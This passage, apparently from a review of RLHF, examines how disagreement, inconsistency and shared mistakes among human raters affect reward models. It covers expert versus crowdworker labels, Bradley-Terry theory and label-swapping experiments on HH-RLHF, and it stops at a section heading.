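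MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts probably have slightly different preferences. Using crowdworkers' labels instead of experts' changed the six models' win rates (how often raters preferred each model's response, with ties as half a win) by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. If the models appeared equally often, each took part in about 3,500 comparisons, and chance alone would typically change a win rate by about one point. Jha's results don't show whether the experts' subject knowledge explains the difference.

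Three language models that Jha used as judges also agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. Jha first thought the experts' labels were noisier, but withdrew this explanation because the most consistent judges showed the smallest difference. Whatever the cause, a developer who reports how often an AI judge agrees with humans should also report whether those humans were crowdworkers or experts.

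### Why the ranking stayed the same

MultiPref's six models ranked in the same order whether the labels came from experts or crowdworkers. A ranking depends on totals, so it can stay the same even when individual labels differ. Suppose that experts prefer model X to model Y in 600 of 1,000 comparisons and that crowdworkers reverse 92 of those 1,000 choices. If half of the reversals favor each model, X still wins 600. If 60 favor Y and 32 favor X, X still wins 572.

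Two models change places only if the reversals favor the lower-ranked one by more than the gap between them. Most adjacent models in Jha's ranking were at least 2.5 points apart, and one gap was 11.1 points. The closest two were 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of changing places.

As more models are ranked, the gaps between them become smaller. Jha estimates that a different group of raters would change the order of at least two models 28% of the time in a six-model ranking, 86% of the time with ten models and almost always with 20. These figures are rough. If the closest pair in the actual six-model ranking has a 38% chance of swapping, the chance of any change in that ranking must be at least 38%, not 28%.

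A stable ranking is therefore little evidence that the individual labels are right, and reward models learn from individual labels. Jha suggests that differences between the groups would affect reward models but did not train any. Random reversals should partly cancel out in a reward model too, because it learns from thousands of pairs, but reversals that follow a feature of the text may not. For example, if crowdworkers favor long responses more than experts do, but all six models write equally long responses on average, the ranking may not change. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels could still learn to score longer responses higher.

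### Lay and expert judgments of emotional support

Emotional support is a good test of whether raters can apply criteria that specialists use. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts, a larger group of crowdworkers and several language models judge 200 conversations in which one person supported another. The raters answered 21 questions from four published or newly developed sets of criteria.

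The experts' agreement with each other varied greatly by question, with a median kappa of 0.58. They agreed well on whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77), which is visible in the text, but less on whether the supporter showed understanding by paraphrasing (0.43). A language model also agreed with the experts more on the questions where the experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers showed little of this pattern, and often disagreed with the experts even on questions whose criteria were clear enough for experts to apply consistently.

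Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied a subtler criterion, whether a response endorses the user's interpretation of events. A response to someone who complains about a friend may comfort them, offer another way to see the situation, or agree that the friend behaved badly. The researchers worry that agreeing, which they call endorsement, could reinforce a distressing interpretation. They had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts as itself, as a close friend and as a therapist. The "friend" agreed with the user's interpretation 13 percentage points more often than the "therapist" did.

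Ninety-four American adults on Prolific then judged 90 of these responses using a simplified version of the researchers' criteria. Two trained raters from a university counselling programme had judged 60 of them. Both trained raters found a form of endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of lay raters also found it in 18 of those (60%). The lay raters gave the friend and therapist responses almost the same average helpfulness score, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

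A reward model trained on helpfulness scores like these would have little basis for favoring either style. But the lay raters may not have been wrong about helpfulness. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with a user who has been treated unfairly can be appropriate, and they did not measure how anyone felt afterwards.

The trained raters were also an imperfect standard, since they agreed only modestly on endorsement (a kappa of 0.40). The 30 cases include only those they agreed on. With so few cases, the lay raters' true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. That range includes their 67% detection rate for responses that offered another perspective, so endorsement may not be much harder to spot.

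In medicine, researchers sometimes ask experts and laypeople different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave five physicians and ten laypeople the same AI answers to 30 health questions from Reddit. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and easy to act on the answers were. This division makes sense because patients are good judges of whether they understand an answer. But a preference label records which response a rater chose, and these ratings can't show whether a physician and a layperson would choose the same one.

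### When ordinary users are the right judges

Many disagreements between raters are not about facts. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters had disagreed. Three of the researchers read 50 examples from each dataset and identified the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
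|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Knowing about jewellery doesn't tell a rater how much the user wanted to read. Another user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. A physicist can judge whether an explanation is correct, but someone who knows no physics can better judge whether it is understandable.

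Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence is a good reason not to treat every dissenting label as an error, but it doesn't show that errors are rare. They selected pairs on which raters disagreed, so a factual mistake that every rater missed would not appear in their sample. For example, the Prolific raters who trusted assertive text could all have preferred a false response. No one asked the raters to judge the pairs again, so some of the apparent differences in taste may come from individual raters being inconsistent.

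Experts also agree less where taste matters more. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared pairs of long AI-written reports, with three experts judging each pair. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.476 on science and technology, but 0.371 on daily life and 0.348 on the arts. This pattern is consistent with expertise helping most when there are facts to check, though the pairs may also have differed in difficulty.

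Experts are imperfect judges, even on technical subjects. The three legal experts in *LEXam* (2025) scored answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10, and their scores differed by nearly two points on average. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement, warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree strongly because they share a bias. Replacing crowdworkers with such a group could raise agreement and introduce a different systematic error.

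Sometimes a developer needs to know the lay view. Courts often ask how a "reasonable person" would have acted or understood something, and judges may guess wrongly about what ordinary people think. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared how language models, laypeople and legal professionals answered the same questions, and found that most models' answers were closer to the laypeople's. This makes those models more useful for checking judges' assumptions about the public than a model that reasoned like a lawyer would be.

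These arguments favor the person who will use the response, but a crowdworker is usually someone else. If she reads a stranger's request about a necklace, she has to imagine what the stranger wants. Even people who judge answers to their own questions can change their minds, as the 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed.

The responses people choose may also not reflect what they want from the product. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), AI answers received higher ratings than human therapists' answers, yet 76% of the users in the study said they would rather take such questions to a human therapist. Someone can like a piece of text without wanting to depend on its source, and a preference label captures only their judgment of the text.

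A single overall choice also forces raters to combine what they understand with what they don't. A rater may rightly prefer the tone of one response without noticing that its central claim is false. Her label then accurately records which response she liked but not which was true, and it doesn't show the reward model whether she was judging tone or truth.

### Has anyone measured knowledge and repeat agreement together?

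No published study appears to have both tested what raters of AI responses know about a subject and had them judge the same pairs twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated its pairs but did not compare raters with different knowledge. MultiPref separates experts from crowdworkers, but the published comparisons use only one judgment per rater for each pair.

The nearest evidence comes from other fields. Freeder and colleagues found that people gave more stable answers on political issues when they knew where the parties stood, but those questions had no correct answers. Jones and Alcock compared the judgments of mathematics experts (lecturers and postgraduates), undergraduates, and nine people who had never studied calculus. They measured reliability by splitting the experts and the undergraduates into two groups each and comparing the groups' rankings, which shows whether judges agree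 with one another but not whether each would repeat a choice.

A study of AI responses could combine these designs. Researchers would first test each rater's knowledge, then show pairs in which a specialist had added an error to one response, and repeat the pairs a few weeks later. The response with the error should be the longer and more confident one in half the pairs. A rater who always picked the longer response and a rater who guessed would then both be right 50% of the time, but the first would repeat every choice and the second only half.

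## What must be true of the labels for a reward model to learn from them?

Random guesses mostly mean that developers need more labels, but a mistake that most raters share can make the reward model score the worse response higher, however many labels it learns from. The reward model can learn the scores its developers want if six conditions hold.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
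| Raters prefer one of the two responses | They guess, or follow a cue such as length |
| Raters understand the criterion in the same way | The score mixes several criteria |
| On each kind of pair, fewer than half the labels favor the worse response | The worse response gets the higher score |
| Raters choose the better response more often when it is better by more | The gaps between scores have the wrong size |
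| Comparisons link all the kinds of response that need scores | Some scores are arbitrary |
| One score can represent everyone who supplied labels | The score suits some people and fails others |

### Having a preference and agreeing on the question

RLHF assumes that raters have preferences to report and that numbers can capture any preference. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace both assumptions back through philosophy and economics in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, and note that some economists dispute them. They also point out that reinforcement learning assumes rewards stay fixed, whereas people's preferences change over time. If raters' preferences changed between January and June, a reward model trained on labels from both months would learn a mixture of the old and new preferences.

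When raters have no preference between two responses, the harm to the reward model depends on how they choose. If everyone picks at random between two equally good greetings, the votes split about evenly and the model correctly learns to give them nearly equal scores. If some raters have a preference and the rest pick at random, the model learns too small a difference between the scores. If the rest always pick the longer response, the model learns to favor length.

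The problem is harder to see when raters understand the criterion differently. Suppose 60% of raters take "helpful" to mean informative and 40% take it to mean comforting. When one response is more informative and the other more comforting, the vote splits 60–40. The reward model learns to score the informative response 0.4 higher, just as it would if all raters shared one definition and found that response slightly better.

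Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for particular items that groups of raters judge differently, or interviewing raters about how they understood the question. The remedy depends on why raters disagree. Developers can rewrite unclear instructions, but if raters understand the word the same way and value different things, separate scores for different users may be more appropriate.

### Random errors

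Some errors have nothing to do with what the responses contain, such as pressing the wrong button. Suppose that every label has the same chance $e$ of naming the wrong response, and that raters would choose response A with probability $p$ if they made no errors. A label then favors A if the rater preferred A and made no error, or preferred B and made one:

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

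Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead over an even split:

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

If $e$ is below one half, the lead shrinks, but the response that most raters prefer still gets most of the votes. If $e$ is exactly one half, the labels contain no information, and if $e$ is above one half, the order reverses.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. The random error in a vote share falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$.

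| Error rate $e$ | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 20% | 25 times |

A rater who guesses at random picks the wrong response half the time, so a dataset in which 40% of the labels are random guesses has an error rate of 0.2. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated 68% of their choices. If guessing explained all the inconsistency, 64% of the choices would be random guesses, and developers would need nearly eight times as many labels as they would from raters who never guessed.

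Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a result of the same form for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. With $n$ labels and $d$ adjustable parameters, the trained model falls short of the best one by an amount that grows no faster than

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

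To keep this limit constant as $e$ rises, $n$ must grow by $1/(1-2e)^2$.

The proof assumes a simplified language model and a developer who knows the error rate and corrects for it. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss for a label and $\mathcal{L}'$ is the loss for the same label reversed, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L} - e\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2e}.$$

Averaged over random errors, this loss equals the loss on error-free labels. Developers don't know $e$, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

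Without the correction, random errors preserve the order of the scores but shrink the gaps between them. With an error rate of 0.2, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.57, a gap of 2 becomes 0.99 and a gap of 4 becomes 1.32. No gap can exceed 1.39, because at least a fifth of the votes go against even the best response.

### Errors that most raters share

The calculation changes when raters miss the same mistake. Suppose that one response is correct and the other is false but more fluent. If 20% of raters see the factual error, they choose the correct response. The other 80% pick the fluent one 70% of the time. The correct response then gets

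$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44$$

of the votes and loses. The reward model learns to score the false response 0.24 higher, and more labels from similar raters only make that estimate more precise.

More generally, let $k$ be the share of raters who see the error and $f$ the chance that anyone else picks the false response. The correct response wins if

$$k + (1-k)(1-f) > \tfrac12, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad k > 1 - \frac{1}{2f}.$$

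If 70% of uninformed raters prefer the false response, more than about 29% of all raters must see the error for the true response to win a majority. That threshold falls to about 17% if 60% of uninformed raters prefer the false response, and rises to about 44% if 90% do. If uninformed raters guess evenly, even a few informed raters will give the true response a majority, so an uninformed majority does no lasting harm unless it leans towards the false response.

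These percentages are invented, but similar results occur. The crowdworkers' ratings in *Style Over Substance* imply that a short correct answer would get only 42% of the votes against a long one with several major errors.

A low error rate across a whole dataset does not rule this out. Suppose that 56% of labels are wrong on a tenth of the pairs, as in the example, and 15% are wrong on the rest. The average error rate is 19%, well below one half, but the majority still favors the false response on a tenth of the pairs. A developer who found that 19% of a random sample of labels were wrong would not know whether the errors were scattered or concentrated on certain pairs.

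If the reward model can't detect the false claims in those pairs, it may learn to score fluent text higher, including on other subjects. If it can detect them, perhaps using facts the underlying language model has already learned, labels on easier subjects could train it to reward accuracy in general. It might then rank the correct response first even though the raters did not.

### Why raters need not be perfectly consistent

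Not every minority vote is an error. The Bradley–Terry model uses the size of the minority to determine how far apart two responses are. If a share $p$ of the votes goes to A, the gap is

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose response A is slightly better than B, and B is far better than C. If 60% of votes favor A over B and 95% favor B over C, the reward model learns reward gaps of 0.4 and 2.9. But if every rater always chose the better response, both votes would be unanimous, and they would still be unanimous if A were far better than B and B only slightly better than C.

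When raters unanimously prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry formula has no best finite gap between the two responses' scores, because a larger gap always fits the votes better. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) analyses data of this kind, for which the estimated chance of winning reaches 0 or 1. A penalty on large scores keeps the gap finite, but the size of the gap then depends on the penalty as well as the votes.

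The raters' votes must split, but each rater can still be perfectly consistent. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula from raters who each add a personal bias to the true value of each response and always choose the response with the higher total. If the differences between these biases follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the vote shares match the formula exactly. The researchers note that randomness in each comparison could produce the same formula.

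In either case, raters must choose the better response more often as the gap between the two responses widens. Lapses of attention weaken that relationship. A rater who picks A 80% of the time may find A only a little better (a gap of 1.39), or she may find A far better but press the wrong button one time in five. Either way, she agrees with herself on 68% of repeats, and the reward model learns the same gap.

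Pairs with an obvious answer can help distinguish between the two explanations. A rater who is unsure only about close calls will almost always get these pairs right, but one who presses the wrong button at random will still get a fifth of them wrong. The crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* almost always marked down responses written for unrelated requests, so they evidently seldom pressed the wrong button, though they may still have guessed on harder pairs.

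### Comparisons must connect the responses

If raters have compared A only with B, and C only with D, their choices don't show whether A is better than C. The mathematician Lester Ford worked out the exact requirement in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates it as a diagram with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. Unique, finite scores exist only if a path of arrows leads from every response to every other.

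Comparing every response with every other is not always enough to estimate their scores, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes. If one response wins every comparison, its estimated score has no upper limit.

Preference datasets fall far short of Ford's requirement. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public site where users compare chatbots, which collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which it either wins or loses.

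Reward models get around this by scoring features that many responses share. In the simplest version, a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$ describes each response, and the reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. The chance of choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$\sigma\big(w \cdot [\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)]\big).$$

Raters don't need to compare two particular responses if comparisons of other pairs have shown how much weight each feature deserves. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on such comparisons approaches the true reward differences as the number of comparisons grows, if the true reward varies smoothly with the features and raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

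The comparisons must still vary in the right ways. If the more accurate response in every pair is also the longer one, no number of labels can show whether raters want accuracy or length. And if every response about tax law is equally accurate, the reward model can't learn how much accuracy matters there unless it can apply what it learned from other subjects.

Developers also have to decide how much the paired responses should differ in quality. Close pairs give better estimates of the quality gap, because its size is hard to estimate from near-unanimous votes, but raters mislabel close pairs more often. In an example from Sun and colleagues, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly. When the variance in response quality is ten times as large, the same raters label 84.3% correctly.

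The researchers suggest having raters compare responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt. This improved the reward models in their simulations, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. But the simulated raters were reward models that could score any response, while a person might struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem.

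### Is the order of the rewards enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, not accurate gaps between scores. Order consistency means that whenever one response is truly better than another, it gets the higher score. If a developer generates 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, doubling every score or moving the scores closer together without reordering them won't change which response is kept.

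To test this, they trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether a response had won its comparison, and used the classifiers' output as the reward. The classifiers generally picked better responses than Bradley–Terry reward models did, except when few labels were wrong. However, the simulated raters were more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, so the experiments couldn't show what happens when most raters make the same mistake. They also used the reward models only to pick the best of 500 responses, not to train a language model.

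The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter more in reinforcement learning, where developers weigh the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, the ideal trained model multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If two responses are equally likely before training and $\beta$ is 1, a gap of 2 makes the better response 7.4 times as likely as the other. If random errors shrink the gap to 1, the order is still right, but the better response is only 2.7 times as likely.

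A developer could compensate by weakening the penalty only if every gap had shrunk by the same proportion, but random errors shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones.

The spread of the reward model's scores also affects how quickly the language model learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model assigns nearly equal scores to the responses that the language model currently produces. A reward model that ranks responses more accurately can therefore train a language model more slowly than a less accurate one that spreads its scores more widely.

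Improving one kind of answer can also mean giving up improvements to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of choosing between fixing a factual error in one answer and improving the style of another. A choice between two responses doesn't show how much better the chosen one is, and the paper proves that no method relying only on such choices can reliably find the model people would like best.

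The Bradley–Terry model estimates the reward gap between two responses from vote shares, which measure how widely raters prefer a response, not how much the difference matters to them. Suppose 95% of raters notice a spelling mistake in one comparison and mildly prefer the response without it, while only 20% notice a wrong drug dose in another. The spelling mistake produces a gap of 2.9 in favor of the better response, but the wrong dose could produce a gap of 0.24 in favor of the worse one.

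Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgments that used willingness to pay to measure how much better one response was than the other. They report that adding these judgments to training helped models prioritise the improvements that mattered most and do better on standard tests.

Ratings such as "slightly better" and "much better" provide similar information more cheaply. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that the Bradley–Terry model has no systematic way to use them, and that existing methods rely on improvised adjustments. Its alternative treats the ratings as ordered categories and predicts them to within one level about 85% of the time. But neither payments nor strength ratings would help with the wrong dose unless raters noticed the error.

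### Raters who want different things

A reward model normally gives each response one score, whoever asks for it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what that score means when choices depend on "hidden context", which is information the reward model can't observe, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' choices. Information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, is very valuable to the few who need it and a small nuisance to everyone else. Suppose it is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to each of the others. The average benefit is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points, but 80% of users vote against it, and the chatbot learns to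 leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of the vote that each response wins against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

A reward model's ranking can differ from what most raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters like a short answer best, then a medium one, then a long one. The other 40% prefer medium, then long, then short. The short answer gets 60% of the vote against each of the other two. The medium answer gets 40% against the short one and 100% against the long one, an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks it first even though most raters prefer the short answer. That may be a sensible compromise, but it depends on which responses are in the dataset, since the short answer would rank first if the long one were left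 out.

Combining labels from different people ranks responses by their average value when differences between raters affect all responses in the same random way. Differences in knowledge don't meet this condition, because a rater's knowledge lowers her opinion only of responses whose errors she can see. The raters who spot a wrong dose are like the students who need the grant, a minority with good reason to care about something the majority overlooks.

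HH-RLHF provides a test, because crowdworkers labelled one part of it for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then checked how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one for jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Reward model | Harmful response preferred | Correct predictions on helpfulness |
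|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model estimates a range of possible scores for each response, and the researchers judged each response by the bottom of its range. Responses that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other have a wide range, so they do badly. The method needs no record of which criterion each rater used, but it also doesn't identify which side of a dispute is right. If most raters condemned a correct response, the method would not correct their mistake.

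### Beliefs about what the system can do

Two raters who want the same thing may also choose differently because they expect different things of the AI system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but worse for one that might swerve.

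Their belief-based preference model gives the chance of preferring one stretch of driving, $\tau_1$, to another, $\tau_2$, as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[A_b(\tau_1) - A_b(\tau_2)]\big).$$

Here $A_b$ measures how much better the actions in a stretch are than the car's usual behaviour, given how the rater believes the car will drive afterwards, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably she chooses the stretch with the higher $A_b$. A rater who overestimates the car will choose the cliff road, and the car may learn a route it can't drive safely.

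In a simplified setting, Dandekar and colleagues prove that if a rater misjudges the value of an action by $\delta$, the trained system loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total reward, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the system's weight on later rewards. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the rater's error.

They also simulated agents that cross a grid with a cliff and sometimes move at random. Simulated raters assumed that 0, 10, 30 or 50% of an agent's moves would be random. The correct assumption gave the best results for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, for which raters who assumed it never did so produced a better result (3.11 points) than raters who assumed the correct rate (1.47).

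In a test of whether real raters behave this way, people on Prolific compared 15 pairs of driving videos, each with a faster, riskier drive and a slower, safer one. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third saw no video. People who had watched the crash chose the safer drive more often than those who had watched good driving ($p = 0.015$), but the effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would have the more cautious average about 65% of the time.

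The evidence is fairly weak. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The researchers also dropped 121 of the 259 participants, 113 for failing quality checks and eight at random to make the groups equal in size. They then analysed only extremely confident answers.

Dandekar and colleagues did not test preferences between text responses. A chatbot's answer is complete when the rater sees it, so she has less future behaviour to imagine than when she judges a car in mid-journey. But a rater who thinks chatbots often get drug doses wrong might prefer a response that sends the user to a pharmacist, even when the other response gives the right dose. Her label would look like a preference for vaguer answers, although it came from her distrust of chatbots.

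### Should developers check labels before combining them?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have worked on how to combine labels before establishing that the labels measure preferences at all. In their view, labels are valid when raters share an understanding of the criterion, have stable views before labeling, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. They acknowledge the counterargument that RLHF already works well and that inconsistencies average out over many labels.

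Both sides are partly right, because the answer depends on the type of error. Random guesses average out over many labels. They shrink the gaps between responses and increase the number of labels needed, but they don't change the order of the responses, so developers can combine the labels without first identifying the guessers. Raters also don't need a settled view beforehand. Someone who has never thought about Schrödinger's cat can read two explanations of it and form a useful preference between them.

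Ghafouri and colleagues' argument is much stronger when raters share a mistake or read the question differently. If a correct response gets 44% of the vote because few raters saw the error in the other response, the labels look the same as if both were correct and the other were slightly more pleasant to read. No method of combining the votes can tell these cases apart without outside information, such as a specialist's check or a record of which raters knew the subject.

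Whether a label is valid also depends on why developers asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may stand in for the developers, who could overrule them at any time. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public.

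When raters stand in for the developers, disagreement is noise and the majority label is usually appropriate. When they provide evidence about a community's standards, developers want to know how opinion is divided, so a reward model should learn from the share of votes. When raters have the authority to decide how the model should behave, they must be a representative or random sample of the public. The few dozen people who produced most of HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels were not such a sample.

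Coyne suggests that a majority label may be defensible on factual questions, based on an argument from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer. But when each rater is more likely to be wrong, as in the example where only 44% choose the correct response, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

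Coyne recommends splitting the rater's task into separate questions and deciding which role fits each one. For example, when comparing two answers about a drug, a pharmacist could provide evidence about the dose, and a representative group of users could decide how blunt the warning should be.

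## How many wrong labels can a reward model absorb?

In theory, a reward model can learn to rank responses correctly even if nearly half the labels are wrong, provided the errors are random and there are enough labels. Researchers test this by deliberately reversing some of a dataset's labels and measuring how much worse the reward model performs. Wu, whose raters defended choices they had not made, also ran this kind of test on HH-RLHF.

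The dataset has 160,800 training pairs. Wu made five versions of it by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of these pairs, then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) as reward models on each version. Because training results vary slightly by chance, Wu trained DeBERTa five times on each version and Gemma-2 three times. Wu then tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

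The smaller model's accuracy was the share of test pairs in which it scored the chosen response higher. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the training labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, when it was no better than chance. The reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscored the other, shrank much faster. Wu estimates that swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one.

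The formula for random errors predicts something similar. Swapping 25% of labels should halve the gap between two close responses, and fewer swaps should halve a wider gap. The smaller model fits this prediction. The larger model's margin shrank less than it could have if the model had reproduced the votes exactly, so either the model did not reproduce them exactly or the curve, which was fitted to only five swap rates, is somewhat off.

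Swapping labels also changed more verdicts than the small fall in accuracy suggests. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model disagreed with the clean version on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The correlation between scores and length also rose, from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped.

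A statistical test that compared a corrupted model with a clean one on the same pairs detected 10% corruption in 64% of attempts and 20% corruption every time. But a developer with a single set of labels has no clean model for comparison.

### Swapping close pairs and clear pairs

In another experiment, Wu used the margins to choose which 30% of pairs to swap. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, and the smaller model disagreed with its clean version on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact and changed 23% of verdicts. It would be bad news if errors on close pairs generally did more damage, because raters are most likely to make mistakes on those pairs.

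However, the Bradley–Terry model predicts the opposite. If 55% of raters prefer the better of two close responses, reversing the labels lowers its share of the vote to 45%. Reversing the labels on a clearly different pair, where 88% prefer the better response, lowers its share to 12%, which should do much more damage. Wu argues that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns, but a clear pair contributes a great deal once its label is reversed, because the loss is largest where the model is confidently wrong. The paper does not specify how the margins used to sort the pairs were calculated, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

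### Choosing the best of 64 responses

A lower margin or accuracy matters only if the reward model leads to worse responses. One test that takes little compute is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Wu had a small language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each corrupted reward model to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Wu then used the clean reward model as the "gold" judge of the picks.

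Picks by a reward model trained on clean labels improved the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% the model's picks were effectively no better than random ones. Yet the corrupted model's own scores for its picks, the proxy scores, kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

Both results at 50% are expected. Swapping half the labels leaves no information in them, so a reward model trained on them should not improve anything. The proxy score rises because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two, even if the numbers are meaningless. If the scores were random and followed a bell curve, the best of 64 would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A rising proxy score is therefore no evidence of improvement at any level of corruption. More usefully, lower levels of corruption also reduced the gain, even though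 they barely affected accuracy.

The gold judge is a weak standard because it was trained on the same crowdworkers' labels. If those crowdworkers preferred fluent falsehoods, the judge would also score them higher, and it would give a lower score to a reward model that picked more accurate responses. It also favors the clean reward model, which is either the judge itself or a matching model trained on the same labels. Wu acknowledges that best-of-N is a simplified substitute for full reinforcement learning, which could do more damage by repeatedly exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

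### How clean were the original labels?

The 0% version of HH-RLHF already contained errors. Wu infers from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers that 10–15% of the original labels were wrong, but that looks too low. If both groups erred independently at the same rate $e$, they would disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of pairs, so 37% disagreement implies an error rate of about 25%. An error rate of 10–15% would have produced agreement of 75–82%. Participants in the choice-blindness experiment agreed with the original labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Some of these disagreements are differences of taste, but the reward model is still trained on the conflicting labels.

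If a quarter of the labels were wrong at the start, swapping another 16.3% at random would make about 33% wrong:

$$0.25 \times 0.837 + 0.75 \times 0.163 \approx 0.33.$$

The total is less than the sum of the two rates because some swaps correct existing errors. By the same calculation, the larger model's 32.6% swap rate gives a total error rate of about 41%. Reward models may therefore tolerate more errors in total than the swap rates suggest, but a real dataset already contains some of those errors before anyone swaps labels.

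Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. If a quarter of those labels were wrong at random, a perfect reward model would score 75%, and any loss of accuracy would appear half as large as it really was. The 0.9-point fall would then be a true fall of 1.8 points.

### Other tests of random errors

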